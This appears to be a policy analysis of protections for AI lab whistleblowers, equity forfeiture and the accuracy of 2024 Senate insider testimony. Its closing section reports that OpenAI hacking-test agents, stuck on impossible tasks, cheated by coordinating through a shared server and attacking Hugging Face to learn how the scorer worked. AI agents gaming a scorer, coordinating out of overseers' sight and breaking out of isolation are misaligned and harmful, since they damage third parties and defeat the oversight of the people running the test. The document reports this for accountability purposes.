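If OpenAI has kept its 2024 promise not to cancel vested units, the three researchers lost their salaries and any unvested equity. Coxon gave up his salary and unvested stock voluntarily when he left Anthropic in September. His first stock would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares on the 19th. He spent the day of the listing at a protest outside the company's headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

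The size of his grant doesn't seem to be public, but the stakes of Anthropic's seven co-founders give a rough idea of how much the listing raised the financial cost of leaving. In February 2026 each held shares worth about $6.8 billion. At the listing price of $83, their combined stakes were worth nearly $150 billion, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), or about $21 billion each, roughly triple their value nine months earlier.

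An engineer who joined in February with a $4 million grant vesting monthly over four years and resigned in December would keep ten months' worth and forfeit the other 38. The forfeited part would be worth about $3.2 million at February's price and about $9.5 million if the price had tripled.

Many of the engineer's colleagues face a similar choice. Anthropic's value on its first day reached about $1.5 trillion counting shares people already held, and $2 trillion including stock options and units promised to employees but not yet vested. These awards account for at least part of the $500 billion difference, and employees who leave usually forfeit them.

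But the listing also makes resignation easier to afford. The same engineer now owns about $2.5 million of vested shares and can sell them without the company's approval once the lock-up ends. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, some of the locked employee shares could trade from the first day. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth when he left OpenAI. An Anthropic veteran with $20 million in shares could forfeit five times as much money as Kokotajlo risked and still be rich. To judge how much a resignation proves about an employee's sincerity, legislators should ask what share of personal wealth the employee gave up.

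In November Coxon also pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz. Since he left Anthropic with no vested stock, the pledge presumably concerns the OpenAI stock he kept. If he carries it out, he will no longer profit personally when OpenAI does well. He could still want the shares to be valuable, especially if the money goes to groups he works with.

Giving equity away is also common at Anthropic, which matches employees' donations of equity. About half the staff take part, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*, so Coxon's pledge does little to show that he is unusually sincere. His decision to leave two months early is better evidence of his sincerity.

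### California's SB 53

Many US frontier lab employees work in California, where SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it includes whistleblower protections.

The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The three fired researchers would probably qualify. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have, and contractors are not covered.

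A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model evading its developer's control.

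Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it an update at least once a month, which resembles part of what the Right to Warn signers asked for in 2024. An employee who alleges retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the lab's action against them. The lab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

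METR isn't on the list of recipients, so Korbak's emails to it would not be protected, but his months of internal warnings about monitoring might be. If he reasonably believed that losing the ability to monitor agents created a specific danger that they would escape control, and told a manager so, he could argue that those warnings contributed to his dismissal. His best legal claim may therefore have little to do with the reason he says OpenAI gave him.

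SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it protects some employees who contradict their company's position. Suppose a lab tells the public that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, and an employee on the safety team knows that it didn't. The employee would be protected for reporting the lab's statement to the attorney general as a violation, but not for telling a reporter the same thing.

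SB 53 doesn't protect employees who sign a letter supporting a bill, because backing a bill isn't a report of danger or lawbreaking. Older California laws bar employers from controlling employees' political activities, and courts have read "political" broadly. Lab employees who signed a letter supporting SB 1047 in 2024 could probably have relied on these laws if their employers had fired them for it.

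California's general whistleblower law protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing if they reasonably believe that their information shows a violation of law. An employee who tells a committee that AI will probably escape human control by 2030 hasn't described a violation. If the employee also testified that the employer had hidden a serious incident in breach of SB 53, the law would cover that part of the testimony.

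### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents but has no whistleblower section of its own. Employees in New York can rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which since 2022 has covered former employees and some contractors as well as current staff. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law, which will include violations of the RAISE Act once it takes effect.

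Section 740 protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, and testimony to a public body investigating the activity. Public bodies include Congress, state legislatures and elected local councils such as the New York City Council. Employees generally have to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. An outside evaluator isn't a public body. New York's law on off-duty political activity mainly covers campaigning and fundraising for candidates and parties, so an employee who signed an open letter for a bill would have less protection in New York than in California.

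From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive protects employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and people who help them. They can report inside the company or to an authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and opened a reporting channel in November 2025.

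The directive also protects some people who go public. They usually have to report to an authority first and wait for it to act, but they can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that they would face retaliation. The Right to Warn signers asked labs for roughly this in their fourth principle. Once someone shows that they made a protected report and were harmed, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

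The information must still concern a breach of EU law, though the breach can be one that is very likely but hasn't happened yet. "This lab is about to release a model without the required risk assessment" would qualify, but "AI will probably kill us" would not. Sharing data privately with an evaluator also falls outside the directive's channels. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco would have trouble using European law to challenge a dismissal there, so the directive is more useful to staff in places like Dublin.

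### The federal bill

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, where it stayed despite a letter of support from 22 groups (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

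The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors on any team, so Coxon would qualify. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

People could report violations of federal law related to AI, a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that might let others, including foreign powers, steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign governments stealing OpenAI's secrets would probably have fallen into the last category, and a board member could well count as someone with the power to investigate.

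In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want several changes. They argue that the bill's requirement of a failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger would give companies a ready defense. A lab that learned of a danger and held one meeting about it could claim to have responded, and the employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The bill also omits violations of state law. A researcher who told a member of Congress that a lab had broken SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the facts also showed something the bill covers.

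The bill also would not cover the evaluators' own staff. If a METR researcher found that a lab had misreported a test result, and the lab got METR to punish them, they would probably have no protection because they work for METR, not the lab. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They also suggest protecting public disclosure where other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious, as the EU does.

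An employee who won a case would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. At a frontier lab, most of the money at stake may be in equity, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled. Suppose a lab fires an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and has $2.5 million in unvested units, and the engineer wins after a year. Double back pay comes to $800,000. If the court doesn't award the lost units and the engineer would rather not return to the lab, they will still have lost more money by reporting than they received.

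The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, and the Supreme Court has extended it to employees of their contractors. Google and Meta have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Anthropic followed in November. An Anthropic tester who tells a supervisor that the prospectus overstated the company's safety testing is now likely to be protected. An OpenAI tester with a similar complaint about what the company told private investors would generally have to take it to the SEC to get comparable federal protection.

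Other bills could change the state protections. The draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June would have created whistleblower protections and overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the proposals would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan has since been reworking the frontier-model section to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. In separate Senate talks, negotiators discussed blocking states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Whether any of these measures would remove SB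 53's whistleblower section depends on wording that Congress hasn't settled.

### A share of the fines

The other approach is to pay whistleblowers. One bill before the New York City Council would give them part of the fines from AI companies that violate laws. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. The federal AI bill offers no reward.

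A share of a fine would rarely make up for lost equity. If the city fined a lab $5 million and gave the whistleblower 20%, the whistleblower would receive $1 million. With a one-in-five chance of a fine, the expected award would be $200,000, which won't tempt an employee who stands to forfeit $2.5 million in equity. It might tempt a former employee who has already sold their shares.

A whistleblower reward that depends on a fine encourages true reports more than false ones, provided that the investigators are competent, because it pays nothing for an accusation they reject. This weakens the objection that a reward gives the whistleblower a reason to lie.

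| Law or bill | Giving data to an outside evaluator | Signing a letter for a bill | Testifying to a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, but older state law probably protects it | No, unless it reveals a specific danger and goes to a listed recipient |
| New York's section 740 | No | No | Only if it concerns a specific danger or a violation |
| EU whistleblower directive | No | No | Only if it concerns a likely breach of EU law |
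| Federal AI whistleblower bill (pending) | No | No | Only if it rests on a violation, a security lapse or a neglected danger |
| New York City fine-sharing bill (proposed) | No reward | No reward | No reward |

### Whether cheaper dissent is worth less

People who trust dissent because it is risky have a reason to worry about whistleblower laws. If speaking out becomes safe, more people will do it, and each accusation may be weaker evidence. The effect depends on who the extra speakers are, which the design of the law influences.

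In this example, the tester from earlier knows whether a lab skipped a safety test, and a legislator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it did. The rates below are invented. The example compares a narrow law, which protects only reports to officials that rest on a reasonable belief, with a broad law, which protects anything anyone says to anybody.

| Protection | Tester accuses if the lab skipped the test | Tester accuses if it ran the test | Belief after an accusation | True and false accusations per 1,000 labs |
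| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 2% | 68% | 30 and 14 |
| Narrow | 25% | 3% | 78% | 75 and 21 |
| Broad | 30% | 12% | 52% | 90 and 84 |

The narrow law makes accusations both more common and more believable, because careless accusers gain little from it. The broad law makes each accusation less believable, but a committee that can check the test logs might still prefer it to no law. With no law, the committee would check 44 accusations and find 30 skipped tests. With the broad law, it would check 174 and find 90. The 130 extra checks would uncover 60 more skipped tests, compared with about 39 from checking 130 labs at random. Either law also makes silence slightly more reassuring. When the tester says nothing, the probability that the lab skipped the test falls to 25%, compared with 28% under no law.

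The worry that dissent means less when it carries little risk applies mainly to claims that nobody can check. If a law protected every prediction of catastrophe, legislators would hear more of them and could no longer tell which speakers had been willing to take a risk to make theirs. None of these laws does that. An employee who offers only a forecast still risks a job and unvested equity, so legislators can keep treating that risk as evidence of sincerity.

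The most important gap is that no law in the table covers employees who talk to an outside evaluator. What Korbak told METR about OpenAI's agents was specific, and METR had the skill to check it. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. He has a point, since a private group may have weak security or its own agenda, and an employee shouldn't be able to hand over a model's design just because they trust the recipient.

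Labs that invite evaluators in can deal with this by contract. Each agreement could name the staff who will work with the evaluator, list what they may share, and require the lab to put any alleged breach in writing. If OpenAI and METR had such an agreement, comparing it with Korbak's messages would mostly settle whether he broke a rule.

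## Have the insiders' claims proved accurate? The Senate hearing of September 2024

Alvin Goldman advises judging rival experts by their track records, which only works with claims old enough to check. Four insiders made about ten such claims under oath at the Senate hearing of 17 September 2024, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". OpenAI had written to senators about several of the same matters seven weeks earlier, so the same test applies to both sides.

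The hearing was the sixth on AI that Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee had held in that Congress, according to his office's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

### What each witness had seen

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became the superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. He knew the company's research systems firsthand. But he left three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o and seven months before it released o1-preview, so he knew those launches only from the outside.

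Helen Toner was a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, not an employee, from 2021 until November 2023. She left that month, after the board fired Sam Altman and he returned within days. Directors mostly see what managers choose to show them, but they see how executives respond to oversight better than most engineers do. Toner told the senators that confidentiality obligations limited what she could say, and she took her examples mainly from press reports.

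Margaret Mitchell joined Google in 2016 to work on the ethics of AI. Google fired her in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Her colleague Timnit Gebru had left two months earlier in a dispute over a paper they had co-written on the dangers of large language models. By the hearing, Mitchell's knowledge of Google was more than three years old. She was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face but testified in a personal capacity.

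David Evan Harris worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. He then helped draft California bills on election deepfakes, so he had also seen technology lobbyists from the legislature's side.

Blumenthal said that all four had left AI companies "based on concerns about commitment to safety". That was true of Saunders, but less accurate for Mitchell, who was dismissed, and Toner, who left after a failed attempt to remove a chief executive.

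One exchange in Hendrix's transcript shows how little an insider may know about their own company. Harris said that Hugging Face still hosted copies of an image-generating model whose training data had included images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell, who worked there, said she hadn't known.

### Could engineers have stolen GPT-4?

Saunders (2024) made the most alarming insider claim in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He said that for "long periods of time" security vulnerabilities would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A thief would have wanted the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it for good.

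Some evidence supports the insiders' claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner had warned OpenAI's board in writing that foreign governments could steal its secrets. He said that human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023. Press reports, including those about the hack, led five senators to write to Altman that month, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*.

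None of this shows that an engineer could have stolen GPT-4. The hacker came from outside and, according to the newspaper, didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about foreign spies. He and Saunders had also worked on the same team, so their warnings may not be independent.

In 2025 OpenAI fired members of its insider-risk team, which is supposed to stop staff from passing model weights to outsiders, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the changes. This evidence is ambiguous, as a company might fire such staff because it takes insider theft lightly or because it wants a better team.

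Saunders's claim is probably true. It was specific, he made it under oath, and hundreds of engineers would have known if it was false. OpenAI had good reason to contradict it but doesn't seem to have done so. Only access records from 2022 and 2023 could confirm the claim, though, and no outsider appears to have seen them.

### Launch dates and safety tests

Saunders also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". In answer to questions, he said the company would start telling customers it would ship by a certain date, then do whatever safety work fitted before that date. Toner made the same complaint about some companies without naming them.

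Her example from OpenAI was GPT-4o, which the company launched in May 2024, a day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. Two months later The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The company said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The two sides roughly agree on what happened but disagree about whether a week was enough, which is partly a matter of judgement.

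OpenAI itself supplied better confirmation seven months after the hearing. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. It then explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it had launched anyway because users in trials liked the update. OpenAI called this the wrong decision. A company rarely volunteers such an account unless it is true. But the episode involved an annoying and sometimes harmful chatbot, not the weapons risks that worried Saunders.

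Toner also said that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo had told The New York Times much the same in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that its Indian tests had used GPT-4, then conceded that they had used an early version. Toner was right about the main point, although Microsoft described the tests as small.

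Saunders also predicted that OpenAI might miss dangerous capabilities in future systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing to a test of that prediction. House members complained in a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. According to a follow-up letter from the same office, OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let the evaluations continue both times. The break-in happened within a week of the second warning.

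If that is right, OpenAI's monitoring worked and its staff carried on anyway, which fits Saunders's complaint about haste better than his prediction about missed capabilities. But Casar is a critic of the company, and he also asked about reports that OpenAI had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, which it had neither confirmed nor denied. Saunders had been gone for more than two years by then, so the incident can support his description of OpenAI's habits only if those habits continued after many of the people who had them left.

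### The new model and biological weapons

OpenAI released o1-preview five days before the hearing. Saunders told the senators that it was the first system to show steps toward biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

Saunders was repeating OpenAI's finding almost word for word. The company publishes a *system card*, a report on safety tests, with each major model. At the time, it rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas under its Preparedness Framework, the policy governing which models it may release. In the o1-preview card, it rated the model medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, giving the same reason as Saunders.

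Saunders left out OpenAI's qualifications. The company had written that the risk was limited because such experts already knew a great deal, and that the model did not enable non-experts to make a biological threat, because that takes laboratory skills. A senator who heard only Saunders would have thought the model somewhat more dangerous than OpenAI's tests showed. Companies also choose which facts to present, and testifying under oath doesn't prevent this.

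Saunders was right about the direction in which OpenAI's models were heading. In July 2025, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "high" in biology, the level at which a model might meaningfully help a novice. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive proof. Ten months earlier, Saunders had told Blumenthal that OpenAI wasn't ready for models at that level. OpenAI released the agent with extra safeguards that it said were sufficient, so any judgment of whether the company was ready depends largely on its own assessment.

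Saunders made one clear mistake when he said that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. OpenAI had reported that a version of o1 with extra training in programming entered that competition, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same rules as the human contestants and finished around the middle of the field. It passed the gold-medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. An OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score with the normal submission limit at the 2025 contest.

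Anyone could have checked this on OpenAI's website, so he probably didn't mean to mislead. But it was the claim he had tied to his own experience, and it exaggerated what the model could do.

### Private beliefs and public lobbying

Toner told the senators that many people in the labs expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, and that some expected it in as little as one to three.

Within weeks, lab leaders were giving the shorter timelines in public. In October 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that what he called powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". (*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as a human.) Executives have a commercial reason to make such claims, so their statements alone don't show what their engineers believe. The July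 2026 letter in which 1,134 lab employees asked for ways to slow AI development is better evidence, because they had no commercial reason to sign it.

Toner also said that the people building these systems thought they could be very dangerous. In her footnotes, she quoted Amodei putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and Altman describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Both men had said these things publicly, so Toner was mainly assuring the senators that insiders meant what they said.

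Harris made two claims of fact. The first was that neither of his former teams at Meta still existed, and press reports support this. Facebook broke up the civic integrity team after the 2020 US election, and Meta disbanded its responsible AI team in November 2023. Meta said it was moving most of the responsible AI team's members to work on generative AI, so less of that team's work may have been lost than its disbanding suggests.

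His second claim, about lobbying, was that nearly every major AI executive had called for regulation, but that they often didn't want "*that* regulation" when faced with a particular bill (Harris, 2024, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*). He said he had seen industry lobbyists get legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, which makes a duty optional.

OpenAI fits part of this pattern, since Altman called for regulation in the Senate in 2023 and the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The rest is harder to check because Harris didn't name the companies, and drafts of a bill show when a "shall" became a "may" but don't usually show who asked for the change.

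The quotations Harris attached are also less damning than he suggested. Arvind Krishna of IBM said he would favor regulation "as long as it is light touch", and Mark Zuckerberg said only that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards". Either man could oppose a demanding bill without contradicting himself. Harris's charge of inconsistency is fairer when applied to those who had asked for firm rules, such as Amodei, who had told the Senate that strict standards might have to slow AI development substantially. But Amodei's company ended up giving SB 1047 qualified support.

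Harris also judged that the two California deepfake bills he had helped write offered a sensible policy framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the day of the hearing. A federal judge struck both down in August 2025, one for violating the First Amendment and the other for conflicting with a federal law that protects online platforms. The ruling doesn't show that the policy was a bad idea, but Harris's work at Meta hadn't given him the knowledge to predict whether the laws would survive in court.

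### Forecasts that run to September 2027

Saunders told the senators it was "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, which means by September 2027. He used the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

By that definition AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully had needed human help. The system was far more capable than anything the senators could have tried in 2024, but research is only one kind of valuable work. Earlier in 2026, the median expert on the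 Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition, although the institute thought its experts were underestimating progress.

It may still be unclear in September 2027 whether Saunders was right, because he qualified his forecast with "plausible" and "as little as". If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he can say that in 2024 it was plausible that it would.

Near the end of the hearing, he said he thought there was "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, though it would probably take longer. He added that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms.

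Whether this has already happened depends on what Saunders meant by "something". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the critical level in cybersecurity, as *Path to Astra* explains. OpenAI reserves that level for models that could create new ways of causing severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That sounds like a catastrophically dangerous system, and the designation came a year before Saunders's deadline. But Blumenthal had asked when AI would be as smart as people, so Saunders may have meant something more general than a system that is very good at hacking.

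Suppose a second witness had said 1% instead of Saunders's 10%. If the event happens by September 2027, it will have been ten times as probable on Saunders's estimate, which is substantial evidence in his favor. If it doesn't, that outcome will have been about 0.91 times as probable on his estimate (0.90 / 0.99), which only slightly favors the second witness. A single forecast of an unlikely event can therefore greatly improve a forecaster's reputation if the event occurs, but does little harm if it doesn't.

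Mitchell didn't accept the question, saying she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She thought developers should build systems for particular tasks that people could test properly. Two sworn insiders, both specialists, thus disagreed about whether forecasting AGI was useful, and nothing since 2024 has settled the disagreement.

When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended on how fast its research went. She had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were not. Progress since then, at least in cybersecurity, has been fast enough to favor the more worried of her two answers.

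### What OpenAI told senators that summer

In July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman a U.S. Senate letter that raised several of the same issues as the hearing. They asked how OpenAI would prevent the theft of its models, whether outside experts could test them before release, and whether it would keep its promise on computing power for safety research. Jason Kwon answered for the company and Altman added some points on social media, neither of them under oath.

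Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). This claim can't be proved false, because it describes an intention and doesn't define "rigorous". The ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows only that the protocols didn't stop OpenAI from overriding its testers. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) similarly promised "the highest standards of safety and responsibility" in an update for the Paris AI summit on its voluntary commitments.

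Altman said that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next major model. The institute announced the agreement within a month, and that December it and its British counterpart published their tests of o1. His claim was specific and accurate, and others could confirm it.

OpenAI also promised not to release a model that crossed the "medium" risk threshold of its Preparedness Framework, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims*. The framework at the time allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. OpenAI released o1-preview with a medium rating, so it kept the promise.

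In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework. The new version dropped the low and medium ratings and allowed the company to release a model with high capabilities if it judged the safeguards sufficient, as it did with the ChatGPT agent. The difference may be small in practice, since the old version also counted safeguards, but anyone checking the 2024 promise in 2026 had to work out what "medium" would have meant. The rewrite also dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracked. In late 2023 Aleksander Madry, then head of its preparedness team, had told senators that individualized persuasion was one of four priority areas. That was accurate at the time, and the o1-preview card rated the model on all four.

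The statement about computing power is the hardest to interpret. Kwon said that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years. According to NDTV, Altman described the commitment as 20% "across the entire company". But ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* pointed out that OpenAI had made the promise in July 2023 when it announced the superalignment team, which it had since disbanded. The original promise was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured *to date*, spread over four years.

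To use invented figures, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 1,000 over the following four years, the 2023 wording would commit it to giving safety research 20 units, or 2% of what it used. A senator who read "20% of its computing resources" would have expected 200 units, so Kwon's statement could be true in the narrow sense and still mislead by a factor of ten.

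Saunders told the hearing that the superalignment team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it had always intended the 20% of compute it pledged to go to safety work across the company. Saunders and OpenAI could both be right. To check OpenAI's claim, an outsider would need a running total of the compute it has used for this work and a list of the projects it counts as safety.

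On whether employees had raised security concerns, the question that Kwon left unanswered, the correct answer was yes, because of Aschenbrenner's memo.

### A scorecard for both sides

| Source | Claim in 2024 | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saunders | Engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Inside fact | Unconfirmed, probably true |
| Saunders | OpenAI repeatedly put speed before rigor | Inside fact, partly judgement | Largely confirmed |
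| Saunders | o1-preview could help experts plan a biological threat | Inside fact | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Saunders | The new model won a programming gold medal | Inside fact | Wrong under contest rules |
| Saunders | AGI plausible within three years | Forecast | Open until September 2027 |
| Saunders | At least a 10% chance of a catastrophically dangerous system within three years | Forecast | Arguably came true |
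| Toner | Microsoft used GPT-4 in India without approval | Inside fact | Confirmed, except for the scale |
| Toner | Many lab insiders expect human-level AI within 10 or 20 years | Inside fact | Confirmed |
| Harris | Both his teams at Meta are gone | Inside fact | Confirmed |
| Harris | Firms call for regulation, then weaken the bills | Inside fact, partly judgement | Partly confirmed |
| OpenAI | Early access for the US AI Safety Institute | Promise | Kept |
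| OpenAI | No release past "medium" risk | Promise | Kept, then OpenAI changed the scale |
| OpenAI | No enforcement of old non-disparagement agreements | Promise | No known breach |
| OpenAI | 20% of computing power for safety | Promise | Not checkable from outside |
| OpenAI | Rigorous protocols at every stage | Company position | Too vague to test |

Excluding claims that are unresolved, vague or only partly confirmed, the insiders were right about five out of six inside facts, and OpenAI kept three out of three promises. Neither record proves much. A source who is right only 60% of the time would have about a 23% chance of getting at least five out of six right and a 22% chance of getting three out of three. For a source who is right 95% of the time, the chances would be about 97% and 86%. The more reliable source is therefore about four times as likely to produce either record, and because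 that ratio is nearly the same for both, the records give no reason to rank the insiders above or below OpenAI.

The calculation gives both sides too much credit because it treats their claims as independent and equally difficult. OpenAI controlled whether it kept its promises, and most of the insiders' confirmed claims were already public when they made them. OpenAI had published the biological finding, newspapers had reported the launch in India, and the closure of Harris's teams was already known. Being right about these shows that the witnesses were honest and well informed, but senators could have found the same information without them.

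The claim about GPT-4 was different, because the senators could hardly have learned it from anyone but an insider. It is also the most important unconfirmed claim in the table. Blumenthal's subcommittee could have asked OpenAI the next day for its access records and any internal reports of the vulnerabilities Saunders described.

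## Do former employees tell lawmakers what company witnesses do not? The hearings of autumn 2026

Two years after William Saunders testified, lawmakers heard from former lab employees twice within a week. Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and on 5 October he, Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner testified to the New York City Council. OpenAI sent nobody to the Senate hearing. Four companies sent witnesses to New York, so the council could ask both sides similar questions on the same day.

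### The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave each of tens of thousands of AI agents a piece of software to break into, and meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the required way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave notes for one another on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked.

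The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later.

Coxon left Anthropic in early September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Business Today's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set to testify*.

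That week Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His letter to Sam Altman mentioned that three Anthropic researchers had just publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide records of how it handled rogue agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. The researchers' warnings made the subject more urgent, but the inquiry was based on what OpenAI had disclosed.

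### Kokotajlo at the Senate

Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing on 30 September. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, though OpenAI could have offered someone else. Private meetings are a poor substitute for testimony, because the public can't hear what the company says and critics can't contradict it.

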